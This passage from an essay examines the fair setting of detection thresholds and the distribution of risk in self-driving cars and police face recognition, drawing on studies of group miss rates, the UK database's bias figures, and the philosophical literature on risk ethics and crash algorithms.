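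The study's groups are combinations of birds and backgrounds, so its figures are not evidence about pedestrians. But one of its checks, comparing a method with random noise, would be useful for any system. Adding noise to the scores also makes abstention more even across groups, because it weakens the link between a score and everything else, including whether the answer is right. A designer who narrows a gap should therefore check that the method does better than noise.

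Abstention rates need not differ much between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on models that predict pupils' answers to mathematics questions. The models abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender, but the rate rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the rise to harder questions, not unfairness. A car company couldn't use difficulty as a defence so easily, because children would be complaining that its cars have difficulty seeing them.

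Small groups are especially exposed because a model with little data about them will often be unsure. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using evidence from the larger groups they belong to in such cases, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This spares small groups from constant referral, but it could also hide what is distinctive about them, for example if the model gave wheelchair users the same probabilities as pedestrians in general.

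*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model refers uncertain cases to people, in lending and in predictions of reoffending. Loan applicants about whom the model is unsure wait longer and depend on the judgement of individual loan officers, while others get a faster and more consistent process. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest, at one bit, for a probability of 0.5. A system that refers everything above 0.9 bits would refer scores between about 0.32 and 0.68. Miscalibration can therefore decide who gets the slower process, because a case scored 0.4 would be referred but the same case corrected to 0.7 would not.

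They prefer to show the human the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain, though they acknowledge that this may not improve decisions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) adds that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for not serving people it would rather avoid.

A loan application can wait for human review, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds and has to act during that time whether or not it abstains. If the car keeps its speed while a human works out what is ahead, a person detected with low confidence bears the risk of the handover. If it slows first, most of the burden falls on passengers and following traffic, as a delay.

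## Setting the detection threshold

Before a car can look again at a doubtful report or hand it to a person, its designer has to decide when a report is too improbable to act on at all. If the scores are calibrated, the answer depends on two quantities. F is the cost of a false alarm, such as braking for a signpost. M is the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm that results when the car ignores someone it could have acted on. If the probability that someone is there is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring the report has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when

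p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should act whenever the probability that a report is true exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Of the reports exactly at this threshold, 99 in 100 are false, and those false alarms together do as much harm as the one miss the car avoids.

The expected harm of a miss, M, is usually much smaller than the harm of a death, because the detector often gets another image in time and most people on the kerb stay there. Suppose a death is as bad as two million needless slowdowns, and one miss in 100,000 leads to a death. A miss is then 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. Gentler responses justify lower thresholds. If easing off protected people just as well as braking, but did a tenth as much harm in a false alarm, a 1% threshold would fall to about 0.1%.

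The rule also works backwards. If a score is a true probability, a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. Autoware's 0.35 would make a miss less than twice as bad, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi's 0.55 would make a miss slightly less bad than a false alarm. Presumably nobody intended either ratio. Detectors' scores are often poorly calibrated, and other parts of the car may detect objects that the detector misses, but the calculation is still a useful check on a threshold that engineers found by trial and error.

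### Two groups and one threshold

Suppose a detector gives each candidate a raw score, which the software later converts to a confidence score between 0 and 1. Within each group, the raw scores follow a bell curve (normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for signposts, bins and other background objects, 3 for people in group A, and 2 for people in group B, who might be children or wheelchair users. At a threshold of 1.5, the car misses 6.7% of group A, whose average is 1.5 above the threshold, and 30.9% of group B, whose average is only 0.5 above it.

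| Threshold | Group A missed | Group B missed | Background objects that cause false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 30.9% |

Lowering the threshold makes both groups safer, but the gap and the ratio between their miss rates move in opposite directions, as they did in the comparison of day and night. The gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to 6, while the ratio grows from about 5 to 11. The lowest of the three thresholds looks the least fair by ratio, although it is the safest for everyone in group B.

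### Least total harm, the worst-served group or equal misses

Comparing standards also requires the number of people in each group and the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm. Suppose that 10,000 candidates consist of 9,000 background objects, 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The last column gives the harm in units of one false alarm. The last two rows assume that the software has some way to identify each person's group, and that it applies group A's threshold to nine in ten background objects.

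| Threshold | Group A missed | Group B missed | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 for all | 60 | 31 | 601 | 2,421 |
| 1.0 for all | 20 | 16 | 1,428 | 2,155 |
| 0.5 for all | 6 | 7 | 2,777 | 3,022 |
| 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B | 60 | 7 | 819 | 2,155 |
| 1.23 for A, 0.60 for B | 35 | 8 | 1,127 | 1,985 |

Of the three shared thresholds, 1.0 causes the least total harm. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 adds about 15 false alarms for each miss it avoids, and lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 adds about 56. Someone who thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm should choose 1.5, and someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should choose 0.5.

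Choosing a shared threshold to minimise total harm gives people less protection when their group is small. The exact minimum is at a threshold of about 1.15, where the car misses 20% of group B. If the numbers were reversed, with 900 people in group B and 100 in group A, the best threshold would be about 0.65, and the car would miss only 9% of group B. The detector and the harm from each error are the same in both towns, but a wheelchair user is more than twice as likely to go undetected where few other people use wheelchairs. Contractualists would object that the strength of her complaint doesn't depend on how many people share it.

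A designer could instead choose the threshold that is best for the worst-served group. This standard alone sets no lower limit, because each reduction in the threshold makes group B safer. At a threshold of 0, the car misses only 2.3% of group B but reacts to half of all background objects. The limit has to come from someone else's complaint, which for an ex ante contractualist is that of the individual most burdened by false alarms. This person might be a cyclist who often rides close behind cars that brake unnecessarily, and whose complaint is much stronger than any one passenger's complaint about delay.

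In this example, a shared threshold can equalize miss rates only by missing everyone or no one. With thresholds of 1.5 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the car misses 6.7% of each group. By coincidence, the total harm is the same as with a shared threshold of 1.0, so the total alone gives no reason to prefer either option. But the car misses 67 people instead of 36, and the increase falls entirely on group A. Compared with a shared threshold of 0.5, the separate thresholds prevent many false alarms, but they make group A less safe without making group B safer, which is levelling down.

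The thresholds in the last row cause the least total harm. They differ between the groups, but both correspond to a 4.8% probability that the candidate is a real person, once the software takes account of the group, as calibration by group would. The miss rates still differ, at 3.9% for group A and 8.1% for group B. To make them equal at 6.7%, the car would have to ignore candidates resembling group A up to a probability of 10%, while acting on those resembling group B from 3.9%. The car therefore cannot both treat equal probabilities equally and miss both groups equally often. This conflict is an instance of the more general impossibility results about fairness.

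### Sorting people before detecting them

Separate thresholds face the same practical obstacle as correcting scores by age, because the software would have to assign each candidate to an age group before it had established whether the candidate was a person or a false alarm, such as a bin, which has no age. For example, a candidate with a raw score of 0.8 passes group B's threshold of 0.5 but fails group A's threshold of 1.5, so the result depends on the group to which the software assigns it.

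If the designer sorts candidates by height instead, all short objects get the lower threshold, including bins and fire hydrants, which will cause many of the extra false alarms. The sorting will also misclassify some candidates, most likely the people whom the detector detects least reliably. If it puts 30% of group B under group A's threshold, the car misses 13.9% of group B (0.7 × 6.7% + 0.3 × 30.9%), only slightly less than the 15.9% it would miss with a shared threshold of 1.0.

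Setting the threshold by place or time avoids judging individuals. A car could use a lower threshold for everybody near a school in the afternoon, when many of the people it meets are children. That lower threshold would not help a child crossing a main road at nine in the evening.

### Who bears a false alarm

A false alarm involves no real pedestrian, so a car's false-alarm rates can't differ between groups of pedestrians as its miss rates can. Lowering the car's detection threshold makes it more likely to detect pedestrians in every group, and the dispute is about how much delay and needless braking this improvement justifies.

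A false face match harms the person it wrongly identifies. A lower threshold finds more suspects but also wrongly flags more innocent people, and these errors may affect some groups much more often than others. The harm from a missed match falls on someone else, either the victim of the unsolved crime or whoever the offender harms next, while the person the software failed to recognise may benefit.

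Who suffers from a false match depends on how the police use the software. In live face recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, so the victim is a passer-by. In a retrospective search, the police compare a picture of an unknown suspect with stored photographs, and the victim is someone whose photograph is on file.

### Searching the UK's police database

The UK's Police National Database contains about 19 million custody photographs. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches on it a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the search software, which Cognitec supplies. The National Physical Laboratory's full report on the test, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, came out in December 2025. The researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, divided evenly by ethnicity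 and gender.

The software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where the volunteer was in the test database. If the volunteer was not in the database, any match was false, and only a threshold could prevent one. The table shows how often those searches produced a false match, and its last row shows the rate of correct matches.

| Volunteers | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
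|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Correct matches, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At 0.80, the false-match rate also varied with age. It was 5.2% for volunteers in their twenties and 0.1% for those over about 40. A threshold of 0.90 removed every false match but made the rate of correct matches differ by race. Of the volunteers who were in the database, the software then found 98% of those who were Asian, 91% of those who were white and 87% of those who were Black.

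In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reported that false matches at some settings were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. The size of that ratio is much less certain than the fact that the rate was higher for Black women. For white volunteers at a threshold of 0.80, the standard error is as large as the rate, as it would be if one volunteer accounted for all the false matches. The rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white women.

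The researchers point out that a false match harms someone in the database rather than the unknown person in the searched picture, though the two usually share an ethnicity and gender. They therefore estimated who would appear as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.70 if the searched pictures followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women would be 9% of these candidates, though they are about 1% of people arrested. White men would be 29%, compared with 69% of people arrested. White men would still be the largest group of victims, so counting victims alone would hide the extra risk to Black women.

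### What the police chose

According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The council reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the council's documents record complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

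The council and the Home Office refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says the rate of correct matches at that threshold is above 99%. In the test, the rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, so the police threshold is probably no higher than about 0.80.

Whether the reversal was reasonable depends partly on how many of the lost leads were correct. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false matches and lowered the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. The police probably lost a larger share of correct matches, because the test pictures were generally good and correct matches from blurred CCTV footage would tend to score lower. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many correct leads were lost, because it combines correct and false leads.

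The police also argued that their checks keep F small. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must check each possible match, and the police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. If the checks work, most false matches take up some of an officer's time but don't affect the person in the photograph, so a low threshold makes sense.

Inspectors later found that the checks didn't always work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a Guardian article on their report of November 2026. Some investigators didn't know that a match wasn't evidence, and some made too few enquiries before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.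 F is therefore larger than the police assumed, and larger for people from ethnic minorities than for others.

Alvi Choudhury's case shows how large F can be for one person. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how officers arrested him for a crime 100 miles away, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. His photograph was on file only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. The police have now photographed him again, and he fears that this will lead to more false matches. Like the risk from a systematic miss, his risk comes from a lasting feature of his situation, which is that his photograph is in the database. People whose photographs aren't in it can't be falsely matched in these searches.

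The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and planned to begin operational testing in early 2026. The algorithm showed no significant variation between demographic groups in the laboratory's tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (November 2026) announced plans for a law on police face recognition and an independent body with power to enforce standards. Such a body could require the police to disclose their threshold. Outside scrutiny had been weak. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the UK's data regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier.

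### One gamble or a million

A doubtful match may be well worth checking for a detective with one unsolved burglary. The council that sets the threshold decides for hundreds of thousands of searches a year, and it can be practically certain that some will point to innocent people. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks which of these viewpoints a machine's designer should take. She calls this the *moral proxy problem*, because a machine that isn't responsible for its own choices acts as a proxy for somebody. That could be a low-level agent, such as the owner of one car, or a high-level agent, such as a manufacturer or regulator who controls many cars.

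The two viewpoints can lead to different decisions about risk. In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, so a *risk-neutral* agent, who considers only averages, would choose it. Thoma thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. Their choice would show *risk aversion*, a willingness to accept a lower average to avoid the worst outcomes.

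Now suppose someone has to set a policy for a hundred independent choices like this. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the certain rescue now seems unreasonable.

In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. The car has a 0.3% chance of killing that person if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car if it changes lanes. Many drivers would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people, though this causes more deaths on average. Over 100,000 independent encounters, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, with less than a 1% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250.

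A detection threshold has the same structure. If ignoring low-scoring reports carries a one in ten million chance of a death in each encounter, a car with 10,000 encounters a year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone that year. A fleet of 50,000 such cars will kill about 50 people a year, with only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing fewer than 30. The manufacturer is therefore in effect choosing a number of deaths, even though each owner's gamble will probably turn out well.

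Risk aversion changes the threshold too. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 1%, but a cautious owner might think it prudent for the car to brake at 0.5%. If the fleet braked for a million reports with that probability, it would brake for nothing 995,000 times and avoid 5,000 misses. Those misses would together be as bad as 495,000 false alarms, so braking would do about twice as much harm across the fleet as ignoring the reports.

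The owner's and the designer's viewpoints both have a good claim, which creates a dilemma. If owners are responsible for what their cars do, it seems unfair to hold them to a choice that makes sense only across a fleet. Where reasonable people disagree about risk, it may also seem wrong for a company to impose one attitude on everybody. Some philosophers therefore favour settings that owners can adjust, and Thoma says that these should then cover attitudes to risk too. But designers do decide for the whole fleet, and they have time to think about it. Thoma argues that the conflict also makes it harder to say that owners and designers share responsibility, because each may be answering for a choice that only the other's viewpoint can justify.

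Thoma assumes that the fleet's repeated choices are independent, so their risks average out, but cars that run the same software can all fail in the same way. Suppose one software version will cause about 50 deaths a year. Another has a 99% chance of causing 40 and a 1% chance of causing 1,000, because a fault could affect every car. The second has a slightly lower expected number of deaths, at 49.6, but operating more cars doesn't average out the risk of the fault. A regulator could reasonably choose the first version, so a high-level viewpoint doesn't always require risk neutrality.

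Thoma's cases also involve weighing lives against lives, whereas setting a detection threshold partly involves weighing lives against delays. A regulator can predict both totals accurately when the numbers are large, but that doesn't show that enough delays justify a death. In Scanlon's example of Jones and the World Cup, the viewers' annoyance doesn't outweigh Jones's pain even though both are certain. A single driver may never meet a wheelchair user in the dark, but a fleet will meet many, so a higher miss rate for wheelchair users will cause a predictable number of injuries to them.

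A regulator who accepts the fleet's view could set one threshold for every car. This seems not to be paternalistic, though owners might object that it is. As Thoma points out, a rule is paternalistic only if it overrides a choice that was legitimately theirs, and whether to risk a pedestrian's life seems not to be their choice. The regulator could still let owners make their cars more cautious than the rule requires, though other road users would bear some of the burden of the extra braking.

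Another reply is that when we don't know people's attitudes to risk, we should choose for them using the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, a principle Thoma considers attractive. It applies to pedestrians, since nobody can ask them before the car arrives. But it also applies to the passengers and the cyclist behind, who face risks from false alarms, so it doesn't clearly favour a lower threshold.

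The regulator could also be risk neutral about the total while limiting the risk to each group. In the two-group example, capping each group's miss rate at 10% would require a shared threshold of about 0.72. Total harm would rise from 2,155 to about 2,530, because the car would more often brake for nothing. For the police database, a similar rule could limit false matches instead of misses. At the rates in the laboratory's test, a limit of 1% for every group would have required a threshold slightly above 0.85.

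## Planning movement among people who are seen unequally well

Once the detection threshold has determined which reports count as people, a motion planner sets how close the car will go to each of them. Every manoeuvre in ordinary traffic therefore redistributes risk, as Krügel and Uhl argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022).

### How a planner scores a path

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) tried to build a planner that distributes risk fairly. At each time step, the planner generates many candidate paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and follows the path with the lowest penalty score.

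A road user's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, at the most dangerous moment of the path. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go. The harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends largely on how much the collision changes a road user's speed:

change in A's speed = closing speed × B's mass / (A's mass + B's mass)

When a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A curve based on American crash records converts this change into the probability of a serious injury, with one version for vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The model excludes age and gender by design, partly for legal reasons.

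Before comparing costs, the planner sets aside any path that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk*. It might therefore stay behind some cyclists instead of overtaking them. It takes a path above the limit only when it has no better option, and then it ignores comfort and travel time and minimises the risk cost alone. That cost combines four principles, each with a weight w:

risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

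| Term | Principle | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | Least total risk | Add up all road users' risks and divide by their number |
| J_E | Equality | Average the difference in risk over every pair of road users |
| J_M | Protection of the worst off | Take the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable, and raise it to a power of at least 1 |
| J_R | Responsibility | Multiply each road user's risk by their responsibility r, from 0 to just under 1, and add up the results |

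The planner subtracts the responsibility term, so it gives less weight to people who caused the danger. It assigns some responsibility to every motor vehicle, more to a vehicle that runs into another from behind, and more to anyone who breaks traffic rules. To test for rule-breaking, it calculates everywhere a road user could legally reach in the time available, and counts anyone who would be hit outside that area as responsible.

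Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized this planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) report in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that one objection in the debate was that the planner's principles can directly oppose each other. In an invented example of such a conflict, a car must pass between a cyclist and a child, neither of whom is responsible for the danger. The worst possible collision is equally severe on every path, so only total risk and equality, which are weighted equally, affect the choice. Risks are given in millionths.

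| Path | Passenger | Cyclist on the left | Child on the right | Average risk | Average difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 8 | 1 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Middle | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The right-hand path has the lowest total risk, but the planner takes the middle path because the risks there are more equal. It would instead choose a path on which all three people had a risk of 4, because the value it minimizes would be only 4.0 there. This would be levelling down, because the passenger would face four times the danger and nobody would be safer.

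The weights are also hard to interpret, because equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. The term for the worst off ignores probability, so it would usually be far larger than the others, and the planner shrinks it by raising the harm to a power. Reducing a harm of 0.5 to 4 millionths takes a power of about 18. At that power, a harm of 0.9 counts almost 40,000 times as much as a harm of 0.5.

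A worse problem with the responsibility term is that the formula, as printed, divides the total risk by the number of road users, n, but does not divide the discount for responsibility. Together, the two terms give each person's risk a weight proportional to 1/n − r, where r is that person's responsibility. With ten road users, anyone whose responsibility exceeds 0.1 has a negative weight, so these two terms reward the planner for endangering that person. The researchers say their design prevents this, so the printed formula probably omits a division, but anyone who implements it should check.

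Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed courses and didn't react to the car. Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so they focused the comparison on the 100 highest risks for each group.

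The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car, because a collision hurts them more. The simulated crashes only partly support this result. For other road users as a whole, the two planners caused similar amounts of harm, though there were too few crashes to conclude much.

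### People missing from the sum

The planner adds up the risks of *detected* road users. If the detector misses the child in the example, the planner compares only the passenger and the cyclist. The costs of the three paths become 11.5, 5.5 and 1.0, so the car takes the right-hand path, and the child's risk rises from 4 to 6. In the planner's figures, the passenger and the cyclist have the same very low risk, so the most dangerous path for the child looks perfectly fair.

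No choice of weights can make the planner account for a child it hasn't detected. She adds nothing to the total risk it calculates and appears in none of the pairs that the equality term compares. She can't count as the worst-off person, and the danger to her can't push a path over the maximum acceptable risk. A planner that gives detected people more room may even endanger her more, because it makes that room by moving into space that looks empty. It can give her some weight only by assuming that somebody may be present where it has detected no one, such as behind a parked van.

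The simulations by Geisslinger and colleagues could not reveal this problem because they modelled uncertainty about where road users would go, but not about whether they were there. When a detector feeds such a planner, people therefore get either full weight or none, depending on whether their detection score passes a threshold. A child who scores just above the threshold gets as much weight as an adult who scores 0.95.

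A wrong label can also reduce the weight a planner gives to the risk of someone the detector has found. The software in Tempe repeatedly labelled Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle. In Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, that label would have selected the harm curve for people protected by a car body. If the planner had also treated crossing there as illegal, it would have assigned her responsibility and discounted her risk further.

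### How well other people can see the car

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the earlier planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its software may have detected enough room, but the other driver may not know the car is there. Their own planner therefore estimates, for each road user it detects, both the risk to the car, given the car's uncertainty about the other person's movements, and the risk to that person, given their uncertainty about the car's movements.

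The planner has three settings. The egoistic setting minimises risk to the car, the altruistic setting minimises risk to everyone else, and the collective setting minimises the average of the two. The researchers simulated 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging, and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. They ran each scenario seven times to test the altruistic and collective settings with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car.

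Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

The collective setting also made the car more cautious when other people couldn't easily predict what it would do. In one merging scenario with low uncertainty, the car accelerated into a narrow gap. With moderate or high uncertainty, it slowed down and joined further back, where there was more room. At one T-junction, it waited for another vehicle to pass, while the egoistic car turned in front of it. This caution slowed the car only slightly. In the merging scenarios, the collective car covered an average of 91.6 metres with high uncertainty, compared with 92.6 for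 the egoistic car. With low uncertainty, it covered 94.2.

These percentages describe estimated risk, which the planner was minimising, so they aren't evidence of fewer injuries. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, and the researchers set those road users' own uncertainty by hand, at the same level for everyone in a scenario. A car that could estimate each person's uncertainty might leave more room for a blind pedestrian, or for a child whose view is blocked by a parked van. But it would have to detect them first, because this method also covers only what the sensors have found. The collective cost is an average, so it gives no priority to whoever is worst off.

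### Where people want the car to drive

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus. Krügel and Uhl tried to find out what Germans would choose in a simpler case. They showed each participant a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and asked them to choose its position in the lane from 99 options. The closer the car was to a road user, the more likely it was to hit them, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest total probability of a collision. Of the 4,104 people who took part, the study included only the 1,807 who answered both comprehension questions correctly.

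On average, participants moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more passengers and closer to the one with fewer. They moved it about as far when they imagined themselves inside it, although this increased their own risk. The adjustments were small. In the researchers' regression, increasing the passengers in a neighbouring vehicle from one to five moved the car by eight or nine positions. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger, even though a collision would be fatal in either case.

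The participants apparently understood that moving off centre made an accident more likely. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 people to mark the position with the lowest probability of an accident, and the average answer was almost exactly the middle. Earlier research on unavoidable crashes whose outcomes were certain had found that people preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers whatever the harm to others. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths. That seems plausible, but participants who moved a picture of a car faced no risk themselves, and more than half of the original respondents had dropped out at the comprehension questions.

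Krügel's doctoral thesis (2024), which has the same title as the survey, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, reviews objections to asking the public. Surveys collect preferences without the arguments for them, the preferences may be racist, and most respondents have little experience of driverless cars. Krügel replies that citizens should have a say because they are the ones in traffic. But a representative sample contains few people whom detectors regularly miss, and the survey's participants could see everyone in the picture. A car that followed their preferences would leave too little room for a group of five children if it had detected only two of them.

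### Minimising harm as everyone's best bet

Some philosophers argue that minimising total harm is in everyone's interest, as long as nobody knows yet who will be in an accident. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2015), apply this argument to cars that weigh potential victims against each other when a crash is unavoidable. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, examine a version by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. If owners could choose their cars' settings, each would do better by maximising their own protection, whatever the others chose. But if everyone did so, everyone would be worse off than if all cars minimised harm. Even selfish owners should therefore want a law that requires cars to minimise harm.

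The argument for minimizing total harm depends on assigning equal probabilities. If N people will be in an accident and you have no idea which of them you will be, you should give yourself a 1/N chance of being each one. Your expected harm is then the total harm divided by N, so the rule that produces the least total harm is best for you.

People who know that cars detect them badly don't have an equal chance of being in every pedestrian's position. The invented town described earlier has a million pedestrians, 10,000 of whom use wheelchairs, and Program A causes ten serious collisions a year, spread evenly among them. A hypothetical Program C causes only eight, but five of the victims use wheelchairs. Someone with an equal chance of being any pedestrian in the town should choose C, but a wheelchair user should choose A, because C raises her yearly risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000.

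Gogoll and Müller can't tell her to ignore what she knows. As Hübner and White explain, Gogoll and Müller treat ignorance of one's future position as a fact about road users, but she knows hers. In an older argument with the same structure, the economist John Harsanyi used ignorance as a moral condition for choosing just rules. Her knowledge can be set aside under his version, but she would then have to accept fifty times the risk because the average person gains. An ex ante contractualist would reject that for the same reasons as in the choice between the town's original two programs.

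Hübner and White object to harm minimisation on different grounds. They compare it with John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever that person's organs would save two or more patients. The lottery improves everyone's chances of survival, yet almost everyone finds it unacceptable. Hübner and White conclude that a car must not bring *uninvolved* people into a crash, for example by swerving into a roadside café, even if this would reduce the number of deaths.

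Hübner and White offer two definitions of the uninvolved. Under the first, the uninvolved are the people who would be unharmed if the car did nothing, so swerving into them would violate their right not to be harmed. Under the second, they are people who may reasonably expect to be safe where they are and haven't chosen to enter traffic. Hübner and White still accept minimising harm among people who are already involved.

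Their constraint has an advantage they don't discuss. A rule against driving onto the pavement protects a pedestrian there even if the detector has missed her, because the car only needs to recognise the pavement. It doesn't protect someone the detector misses in the road. The definition by choice also needs care, since a wheelchair user may be in the road only because a parked car or a high kerb blocks the pavement.

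### Occupants, outsiders and responsibility for the risk

Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that carmakers shouldn't favour the people who buy their cars, even though they have a commercial reason to do so. In one of his cases, a driverless car with one occupant meets a bus on the car's side of a cliff road. If the car continues, there is about a 90% chance that the bus will go over the cliff with 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. On average, continuing would cause about 28 deaths and hitting the wall would cause fewer than one.

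Berkey also objects that cars that favoured their occupants would move danger from richer people to poorer ones, because the first private buyers of driverless cars are likely to be wealthier than average. He thinks that if everyone could afford a driverless car, people who bought one might reasonably claim extra protection for having chosen the safer option. But people who can't afford one haven't made a choice that could justify exposing them to more risk. The same reasoning seems to apply to people whom cars detect badly, since a child, for example, can't choose to be taller.

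Berkey's principle itself protects them less. He wants risks to be as equal as possible, but puts reducing total injuries first when the two aims conflict. He expects few conflicts, because nobody can usually predict who will be in which position in an accident. He mentions one exception, someone who regularly drives a certain road in only one direction. A wheelchair user is also an exception, because her position is predictable on every trip she makes. In the invented town, Berkey's order of priorities favours Program C.

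He suggests that vehicle occupants should bear more of the risk than pedestrians and cyclists, who pose little or no danger to others. On this view, a badly detected pedestrian has a claim against passengers, but not against other pedestrians, whom Program C makes safer by increasing her risk.

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, bases a similar conclusion on responsibility. In one case, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering into Sven, who is walking along the footpath. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to hit Sven, even to save three people, because the students' recklessness created the danger. In a second case, misleading signs send three marathon runners into traffic through no fault of their own. The driver may then minimise harm, even by hitting a man walking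 back to work.

Kauppinen holds people responsible for a risky situation if they acted voluntarily, could have known they were creating a significant risk, and could have acted otherwise without unreasonable burden. Users of driverless cars normally meet these conditions, so by default the car should direct risk towards them and away from innocent outsiders. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue elsewhere that a user whose car crashes has done nothing different from other users and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this shows the user isn't to blame, but somebody still has to bear a risk the user chose to create.

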